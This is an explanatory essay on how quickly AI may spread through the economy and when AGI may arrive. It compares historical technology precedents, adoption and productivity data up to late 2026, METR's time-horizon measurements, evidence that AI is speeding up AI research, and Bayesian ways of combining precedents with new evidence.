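Computers contributed more to growth than Solow's remark suggests. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, compared growth from steam in Britain with growth from electricity and information technology in the United States. He found that information technology's contribution was already relatively large before 1995. The slow growth may have seemed puzzling partly because people expected too much too soon.

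### Steam engines and horses

Crawford's essay for Roots of Progress (2024) describes a slower transition. Someone who saw Newcomen's steam engine in 1712 could have correctly predicted that engines would replace horses, but farmers were still ploughing with horses two hundred years later.

Most of that delay came from the limits of the engines themselves. Newcomen's could only push back and forth, so the best way to run a factory with one was to pump water uphill and let the water turn a wheel. Steam engines never became light enough for most farms, where heavy machines damage the soil, so tractors came only with the petrol engine. Railways increased the number of horses at first, because horses still had to carry goods from the station to the farm or the house.

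Crawford guesses that the transition to AI will take decades. He notes that farming took thousands of years to spread and industry took centuries, so he expects AI to be faster than either. When he wrote, AI systems had little memory, planned badly and were unreliable.

In his two main examples, steam engines spread slowly because they worked poorly for most jobs, and electric motors spread slowly largely because factories were unsuited to them. Rapid progress in AI would remove the first kind of obstacle but not necessarily the second.

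### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the second kind will hold AI back whatever happens in the laboratories. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy, but over decades.

*Lab vs. Life*, a Second Thoughts summary that they checked in draft, sets out the four stages in their argument. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using the products, and organisations and laws change to suit them. Each stage provides lessons that the earlier ones need. A chess program can learn by playing itself for a few hours, but developers of self-driving cars need experience on real roads, which they cannot safely rush.

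Another of their examples is a tool that the software company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. After experiences like that, hospitals have good reason to adopt such tools slowly.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between how many people use AI and how much they use it. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity follows from a simple sum:

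gain = share of hours worked with AI × extra output in those hours

Their figures imply that workers produce about 25 per cent more in the hours when they use AI, which gives a total gain of between 0.125 and 0.875 per cent. At that rate, workers would have to use AI for 40 per cent of their hours to raise productivity by 10 per cent. If AI doubled their output while they used it, 10 per cent of their hours would be enough.

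A later guide in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology predicts slow effects "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", because many of the obstacles lie outside the software. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious. The guide also describes its view as partly a recommendation that people keep control of important decisions, which would itself slow the spread of AI.

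One example in the guide counts slightly against them. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, hardly anyone was using them. In 2025 the company made ChatGPT choose the right model automatically, and use of the reasoning models rose dramatically. The delay ended because OpenAI changed the product, and users didn't have to do anything.

### A tool or a worker?

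Factory owners had to redesign their buildings themselves because an electric motor could not do it. If an AI system could work out how a company operates, find its own tasks and reorganise the work, electrification would be the wrong reference class, and skilled people joining the workforce would be a closer comparison.

Patel (2025), who hosts a podcast on AI, makes this argument most directly in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He quotes the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who says AGI will be able to join the economy immediately, as skilled and enterprising immigrants do. Patel thinks AGI would be even easier to take on than a person, because it could read all of a company's files in minutes and an employer could copy a system that had already performed well instead of hiring someone untested.

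Patel concludes that existing AI is spreading slowly because it lacks certain abilities, mainly the ability to learn on the job. People pick up a hundred small skills specific to their workplace, but developers have to train models separately for many of them. He expects AGI within a decade or two, so he agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that the next few years will bring limited change, but for a different reason.

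The AI Futures Project, whose widely read scenario *AI 2027* describes very fast progress, thinks that even today's systems fit into work much as a paralegal fits into a law office. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption, and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most cautious. Hospitals may have no good sepsis tool, but in one study 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions to organise it. The project accepts that industrial uses will face more barriers, especially where firms need robots or new factories.

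Skilled immigrants are a good comparison for AI in computer jobs that one person can do alone, but a worse one in regulated work, because a foreign doctor may need years to get a licence. A few immigrants change an economy very little, so the size of AI's effect depends on how many copies of a system the available chips can run.

The economist Tyler Cowen argues in *Why I think AI take off is relatively slow* that the weakest performer determines the result in some kinds of work. Once AI is very good, he expects the weakest performers to be the people working with it, who won't improve nearly as fast as the AI.

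To see how such a bottleneck works, suppose a planning application takes 100 days, of which 20 go on preparing documents and 80 on a public consultation and a committee's decision. AI that prepares the documents instantly would cut the total to 80 days. Even a much better AI couldn't cut it further unless the council changed its rules, and people would still have to agree to the new rules, however well an AI drafted them.

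### How far AI had spread by late 2026

The two views lead to different predictions about where AI should spread first. If organisations are the main obstacle, individuals should take it up quickly while companies and public services lag. If the models' limited ability is the main obstacle, spending should jump wherever they become good enough to do the work.

| Measure | Figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
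| American firms that had adopted AI | About 18% | End of 2025 |
| Americans using generative AI for work | About 41% | November 2025 |
| Businesses using AI in a four-country survey of executives | 69% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| Anthropic's quarterly revenue | $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier | Third quarter of 2026 |
| Waymo's driverless taxi rides | More than 500,000 a week | November 2026 |

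The first two figures come from Allen (2026), *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, and the third from the American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The gap between 18 and 69 per cent shows that such surveys should be compared with caution, because they sample different businesses and can define "use" differently. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed American executives for *AI, Productivity, and Work* and describe adoption as widespread but shallow, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view well.

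Anthropic's revenue, which Fortune reported in November 2026 from a securities filing, fits Patel's view better. As models improved quickly, it grew twelvefold in a year, far too fast for most customers to have redesigned their organisations first. Patel wrote in December 2025 that AI companies' revenue was four orders of magnitude (a factor of 10,000) below what AGI could earn, because knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. That gap is closing quickly but is still very large, since Anthropic's $17 billion a quarter amounts to $68 billion a year, about one three-hundredth of $20 trillion.

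Waymo is a harder case for both sides. A driverless taxi uses existing roads and does an existing job, so nobody has to redesign a city for it. If the comparison with skilled workers held, it should have spread as soon as it could drive. Brooks writes that Waymo now has permission for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny fraction of the city's cars. Somebody has to build, maintain and get approval for each Waymo vehicle. Fortune reported that California barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026 after several of its cars entered a construction closure.

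Waymo was delayed partly because the cars of 2012 weren't capable enough to provide half a million rides a week. But its recent growth still depends on factories, regulators and road tests. AI that works only on a computer doesn't depend on factories, and often doesn't depend on regulators or road tests either.

### The small gains in productivity

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former White House adviser, used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate how much the AI boom has changed the American economy. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3 per cent of GDP (the value of everything the economy produces). About 1 percentage point of that went on imports, which do not add to American GDP. The building boom therefore raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent, or 0.6 per cent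 with the accompanying rise in share prices.

Those figures measure the effect of building data centres and of richer shareholders spending more. They leave out any gain from workers using AI, which is the subject of the argument about adoption. Furman believes such gains have begun but calls the signs of them "debatable and not large".

He guessed in an interview that July that AI had added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019 (Feng, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*). American productivity had grown by an average of 2.1 per cent a year since the end of 2019, or more than 14 per cent altogether, so AI would account for about a thirtieth of the growth.

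Furman also divided firms into three groups. Some have become less productive because they are paying people to work out how to use AI and have gained little from it so far. Most have not seriously started, and perhaps a tenth have made large gains. Economists call this pattern a J-curve because productivity falls before it rises. Factories were in a similar position when they had bought electric motors but kept their shafts.

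Other researchers mostly agree that AI's effect on productivity is small so far. Productivity has grown faster than its pre-pandemic trend since late 2022, but in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, Cakir Melek and Miller (2026) found that a few industries produced most of the gains and that AI adoption explained little of the change. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) think the improvement mostly began before generative AI, though they expect large effects later. But in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas (2026) thinks revised figures published by March 2026 already show signs of gains from AI.

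Small gains in 2026 do not settle the argument, because both sides expected them. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that organisations have not adapted, and Patel would say that the models still lack essential skills. oliviahelens points out in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that a gradual start does not prove that AI will continue to behave like earlier technologies. Jobs that need no licence, robot or new building would provide better evidence. If models become able to do all of such a job and employers still take decades to use them, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been right.

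### Two dates that can both be right

Suppose, for illustration, that two forecasters agree a laboratory will build AGI in 2030. The first expects AI to follow the electric motor, with a surge in productivity after 36 years, in 2066. The second thinks AGI will join the workforce as skilled people do and expects the surge after five years, in 2035. Their economic forecasts differ by 31 years, though they agree about the technology. Someone who saw only 2030 in one headline and 2066 in another might think one of the forecasters must be wrong about AGI.

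Furman gives one reason an invention can appear long before it changes the economy. In the Harvard Gazette's *Who'll win AI race?* (2026), he compares the best AI models to cars that can go 500 miles an hour. Racing drivers would want one, but for most people it would be no more useful than a car that goes 100. He thinks how people use AI in their jobs matters much more to the economy as a whole than who has the best model.

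Economic change could also come before AGI. Furman said in an interview that businesses use only a small part of what existing models can do, so productivity could rise for years even if the models stopped improving. In that case the adoption lag began around 2022, and a lag as long as the electric motor's 36 years would end in 2058, regardless of when AGI arrives.

The date also depends on how much change a forecaster requires. Furman expects productivity growth to rise from about 1.5 to 2.5 per cent a year and rejects hopes of 10 per cent. Output per hour doubles in 47 years at 1.5 per cent, in 28 years at 2.5 per cent, and in just over seven years at 10 per cent. If growth reached 2.5 per cent, an economist could reasonably say that the economy had been transformed, while someone waiting for 10 per cent would say that little had changed.

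Patel's two dates are unusually close together because of how he recognises AGI. He defines it as AI that could completely automate 95 per cent of knowledge-work jobs, and he treats the lack of trillions of dollars in revenue as evidence that it does not exist yet. If licensing rules and cautious managers limited the use of a system that could do all that work, it would fail his revenue test, though it might already meet his definition.

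## How much should old precedents count against current evidence?

Davidson's formula leaves out what AI systems can do, so his figures are only a starting point. How far to adjust them depends on how quickly AI systems are improving and whether they have begun to speed up AI research.

### Measuring AI by the length of a task

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

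1. METR pays skilled programmers and other specialists to do each task as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it relies on experts' estimates instead.
2. An AI model attempts each task six times. Most of the tasks are in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. Reviewers look for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success for each length of task. The 50 per cent time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

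One simple curve of this type, for a model with a time horizon of h hours attempting a task that takes a person t hours, is:

chance of success = h / (h + t)

If h is 2, the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing a two-hour task, a 20 per cent chance for an eight-hour task and an 80 per cent chance for a half-hour task. Its 80 per cent time horizon is therefore a quarter of its 50 per cent horizon. METR's curves vary in steepness, but the 80 per cent horizon is always shorter.

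A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish several times faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

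| Models | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Best public models | By November 2026 | Up to 27 hours | – |

The first two rows come from METR (2026), which re-estimated older models on a larger set of tasks. The last row comes from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* used new and harder tasks and found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with an average of about seven months from 2019 to 2025.

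If the faster rate continued, models would reach a working month (about 167 hours) in September 2027 and a working year (2,000 hours) in October 2028. At the older rate, those dates would be June 2028 and July 2030. Both calculations use only data from 2019 onward.

Cotra, who now works at METR, tried this kind of forecast in January 2026. The long-run trend pointed to a time horizon of slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised that to 24 because progress might have sped up. Weeks later METR measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original forecast, although the comparison is loose because the tasks changed. Recent trends have therefore worked quite well over a year, and one surprising measurement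 was a poor reason to abandon them.

### How far to trust the measurements

The time horizons are rough estimates. In METR's January 2026 set of tasks, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, because the best models could do nearly everything in the set. Small choices in the analysis then matter more. Correcting one statistical mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent (METR, 2026).

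ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. A systematic error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. If models double their horizon every 3.6 months, a 2.3-fold error in the horizons shifts any forecast date by only a little more than four months.

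A more serious problem is that people want to know how well AI does work that no program can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's tests of judgement. In one, models designed new AI tests for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kapoor, who expects AI to spread slowly, said these results did not surprise him.

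Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the most careful recent case for later dates, concerns this gap between tests and ordinary work. It uses figures that OpenAI and Google have published about tasks inside their own companies. AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after Naam adjusts for unclear or impossible requests, and 9 minutes long at Google. The task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google one.

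A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which at METR's rate would delay a forecast by only 18 months. Naam's case therefore depends much more on his other finding, that OpenAI's 80 per cent figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

OpenAI's figures for harder tasks are less favourable to him. *Research acceleration* reports that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October 2026. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, so the length they could handle at that level of reliability more than doubled in seven months. They succeeded at 79 per cent of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of jobs writing code to run finished models.

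OpenAI's agents succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people about three hours, roughly a ninth of METR's figure of 27 hours. Much of that difference may come from how people's times are measured. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam reports an estimate that an expert could be up to ten times faster. That doesn't explain the gap at an 80 per cent success rate. Most likely, models can do some long tasks but still fail too many short ones, which would be a serious obstacle to replacing a researcher.

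### Is AI speeding up AI research?

None of Davidson's precedents contributed to its own invention. A half-finished aeroplane, for example, did not help the Wright brothers think faster. But if AI already speeds up AI research, ten years of future work could achieve more than ten years did in the past.

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic looking for this effect, with access to unreleased models, internal data and staff. It concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true multiple could be nearer 1.3 or 3. Scores on the company's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's rough estimate that AI caused 80 per cent of the speed-up.

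There are good reasons for caution. METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from every developer, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders also can't check the best evidence, because Anthropic removed most of the material METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish told critics that publishing this material could give rivals a roadmap.

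On the other hand, METR does not seem to have found what it expected. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that its team had not predicted a substantial acceleration. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.)

In informal polls, Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model said it made them about twelve times as productive, a much bigger effect than METR reported. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, but they are closer to a doubling than they look. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing for himself, has considered how other work becomes the bottleneck when coding gets faster. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes it twelve times faster, while the other half stays the same, the whole project takes 1/2 + 1/24, or 54 per cent, of its old time. That is a speed-up of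 1.8, and even instant coding would only raise it to 2.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up even though AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. People had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company credited its latest model's unusually high score to more computing power and investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive there, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

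The October account is better evidence because it includes measurements. The situation may also have changed between the two dates, since Google DeepMind released more models in that time. An executive can also call AI's help a major factor without meaning that progress has accelerated. For now, the evidence for a doubling comes mainly from one company.

We can model a doubling of research speed in Davidson's formula by counting each future year as two. From the end of 2026, with a 1956 start and a first-trial probability of 1/100, this raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 10/179 to 20/189, or from 5.6 to 10.6 per cent. Doubled speed alone therefore does not justify expecting AGI within a few years, unless a forecaster also believes that AGI is already close or that research will keep getting faster. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it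 was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the visit.

### What forecasters expected in late 2026

The METR report led several forecasters to bring their dates forward. The AI Futures Project had already done so once that year, in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), where its head, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it.

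The project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from 10 November, went much further and used two harder targets. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a forecast on 25 November, which Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*. Legg uses "minimal AGI" to mean an AI that can do the kinds of thinking people can typically do. In 2011 he gave human-level AI an even chance by 2028, so his view has changed far less than most. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the AI Futures Project's changes but thought some people were overreacting.

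| Forecaster | Target | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Shane Legg | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |
| thezvi | AI that can fully automate AI research | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |

The AI Futures Project's figures assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. The forecasts also have very different targets. An AI could match a typical person at most kinds of thinking well before it beat the best expert in every field, so Legg could be right about 2027 even if the project is wrong.

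These four forecasts are not independent evidence, because the forecasters read each other's work and some were reacting to the same METR report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls the group most worried about AI a small world, and adds that most of its members still think extreme dangers are more likely years away than months. A reader of Scott Alexander's blog points out in *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project* that Cotra and another Open Philanthropy researcher, Joe Carlsmith, both later revised their estimates in the direction that opinion around them had moved.

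### Combining a precedent with new evidence

Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine a starting estimate (a prior) with evidence. With a 1956 start and a first-trial probability of 1/100, Davidson's formula gives AGI by 2036 in 56 of 1,000 possible futures from the end of 2026, and no AGI by then in the other 944.

Suppose that evidence like today's would have appeared in 80 per cent of the futures with AGI and 4 per cent of those without. Then 45 of the first group and 38 of the second fit what we have seen. AGI arrives by 2036 in 45 of those 83, or 54 per cent.

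The likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 4, or 20. It measures how much more probable the evidence is if AGI arrives by 2036 than if it does not. The general rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. If we count from Babbage's paper, the prior is 3.4 per cent, or odds of 10 to 288. Multiplying those odds by 20 gives 200 to 288, or a probability of 41 per cent.

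The ratio of 20 is invented. The next table shows how much the answer changes with other ratios and with Davidson's preferred first-trial probability of 1/300.

| Likelihood ratio | 1956 start, 1/100 | 1837 start, 1/100 | 1956 start, 1/300 | 1837 start, 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (evidence tells us nothing) | 5.6% | 3.4% | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 19% | 12% | 10% | 8% |
| 20 | 54% | 41% | 35% | 29% |
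| 100 | 86% | 78% | 73% | 67% |

Moving the start from 1956 to 1837 to include Babbage has the same effect as dividing the likelihood ratio by 1.7, or by 1.3 if the first-trial probability is 1/300. Informed people disagree about the ratio by far more than that, so whether forecasters count Babbage matters less than which ratio they use.

### What would justify a high or a low ratio?

The ratio depends at least as much on the futures without AGI as on those with it. A forecaster has to estimate how often AI would look this impressive in 2026 and still fall short of AGI ten years later. A ratio of 20 is about right if the estimate is 4 per cent, but the ratio is only 4 if the estimate is 20 per cent.

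Deep Blue's chess victory in 1997 is an example of evidence that deserves a low likelihood ratio. A program could beat the world champion without being able to do anything else, so the win was almost as likely if AGI was far away as if it was close.

METR's chart has some of the same weakness. Time horizons could keep doubling on tasks a program can check while models stay poor at choosing research directions, and the chart would look the same for years whether or not AGI was near. Better results on the tests of judgement would deserve a higher ratio because they are harder to explain if models are still poor at choosing research directions. Reliable success on OpenAI's and Google's short internal tasks would also deserve a higher ratio, as would a measured speed-up at several companies whose data outsiders could check.

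Forecasters can also inflate the ratio by counting the same evidence more than once. Suppose five tests each have a ratio of 3. If they were independent, the combined ratio would be 3⁵, or 243, and would raise a prior of 5.6 per cent to 93 per cent. If all five mostly measured skill at checkable computer tasks, the combined ratio might be little more than 3, which would raise the prior only to about 15 per cent. Time horizons and Anthropic's index overlap heavily in this way.

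We can also work backwards from a forecast to the likelihood ratio it implies. With a 1956 start and a first-trial probability of 1/100, the chance of AGI in 2027 alone is 1/170, or 0.6 per cent. Raising that to Legg's 65 per cent takes a likelihood ratio of about 310, or about 530 counting from Babbage. Part of the gap between the two probabilities arises because Legg's target is easier than Davidson's AGI and so should have a higher prior. Even so, anyone who accepts a forecast like this must believe that the present evidence would be extremely surprising if AGI were not about to arrive.

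That seems too strong while models still fail at short tasks and tests of judgement. A ratio of 1 seems just as hard to defend, because it would mean we had learned nothing from the progress since 2020.

### The case for precedents

The best reason to use precedents is that people who study only the case in front of them tend to be too optimistic. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes a team he led in Israel to write a school textbook. Everyone on the team estimated that it would take between one and a half and two and a half years. Kahneman then asked a curriculum expert on the team how long similar teams had taken. About 40 per cent had never finished, and the rest had all taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team took eight. The expert had known about the other teams when he made his own estimate but had not thought to use that knowledge.

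The example works because other teams had written textbooks under much the same conditions, and the expert could remember how those projects ended. AGI has no such set of similar cases, so anyone can choose a convenient precedent. Suppose three forecasters all count from AlexNet in 2012. One compares AGI to the atom bomb, which took 15 years in Davidson's list, and gets 2027. Another uses the list's median of 75 years and gets 2087. The third uses the 111 years from Babbage's paper to the Manchester Baby and gets 2123.

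People on forecasting forums call it reference class tennis when each side keeps answering the other with a new reference class. One remedy is to choose several precedents before working out what they imply, then see how much the forecast changes from one to the next. Davidson did something close to this, and his method is much harder to abuse than a single analogy.

Defenders of precedents can also point out that studying the current evidence involves just as much choice, since a forecaster can quote METR's 27 hours or Google's 9 minutes. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Kokotajlo objected to the whole distinction, complaining that people used "outside view" for everything from base rates to trends and experts' opinions. He suggested naming the particular method instead, which is sensible because the categories overlap. METR's trend measures AI directly, but extending it to 2028 assumes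 that the next two years will resemble the past few, which is also an argument from precedent.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who expects advanced AI to be extremely dangerous, rejects this use of history more completely. In *The Outside View's Domain* (2009), he argued that past cases are a good guide to a new one when the same kind of process produces both, as with students predicting when they will finish their homework, but a poor guide when the processes differ, however alike the cases look. By that standard, the wait for Babbage's engine is a poor guide to the wait for AGI, because it depended on machinists, sponsors and customers, and nothing connects its length to the number of discoveries AGI still needs.

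*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) applies a similar argument to Cotra's anchors. The human brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would have predicted AGI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computers use power differently, and Yudkowsky thinks they also use computation differently.

He also doubts that we would notice when AGI was close. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) gives the example of Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away. They flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction in uranium at about 10 per cent, three years before he produced one.

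Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, answered Yudkowsky's 2021 essay in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He thought the anchors were more useful for setting rough limits on the date than for predicting it. We can treat Babbage the same way. The long wait doesn't show whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2060, but it does suggest that confident forecasts need strong evidence. A better analogy would not answer Yudkowsky's objection, since he denies that any analogy supplies a date.

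His argument removes one reason to expect AGI late, but it doesn't give a reason to expect it soon. Wright and Fermi were too pessimistic, but Simon and Minsky knew their own field just as well and were too optimistic. A forecaster who discards all precedents still needs a starting probability and will probably take it from intuition, which is harder for others to check.

Yudkowsky once made a forecast that tested his approach against a rival's. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who relied more on steady trends, gave AI less than an 8 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave it more than 16 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. By the rule above, that result favours Yudkowsky's approach by a likelihood ratio of at least 2. Someone who had trusted the two men equally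 should have come to trust Yudkowsky about twice as much, which is a modest change for such a famous result.
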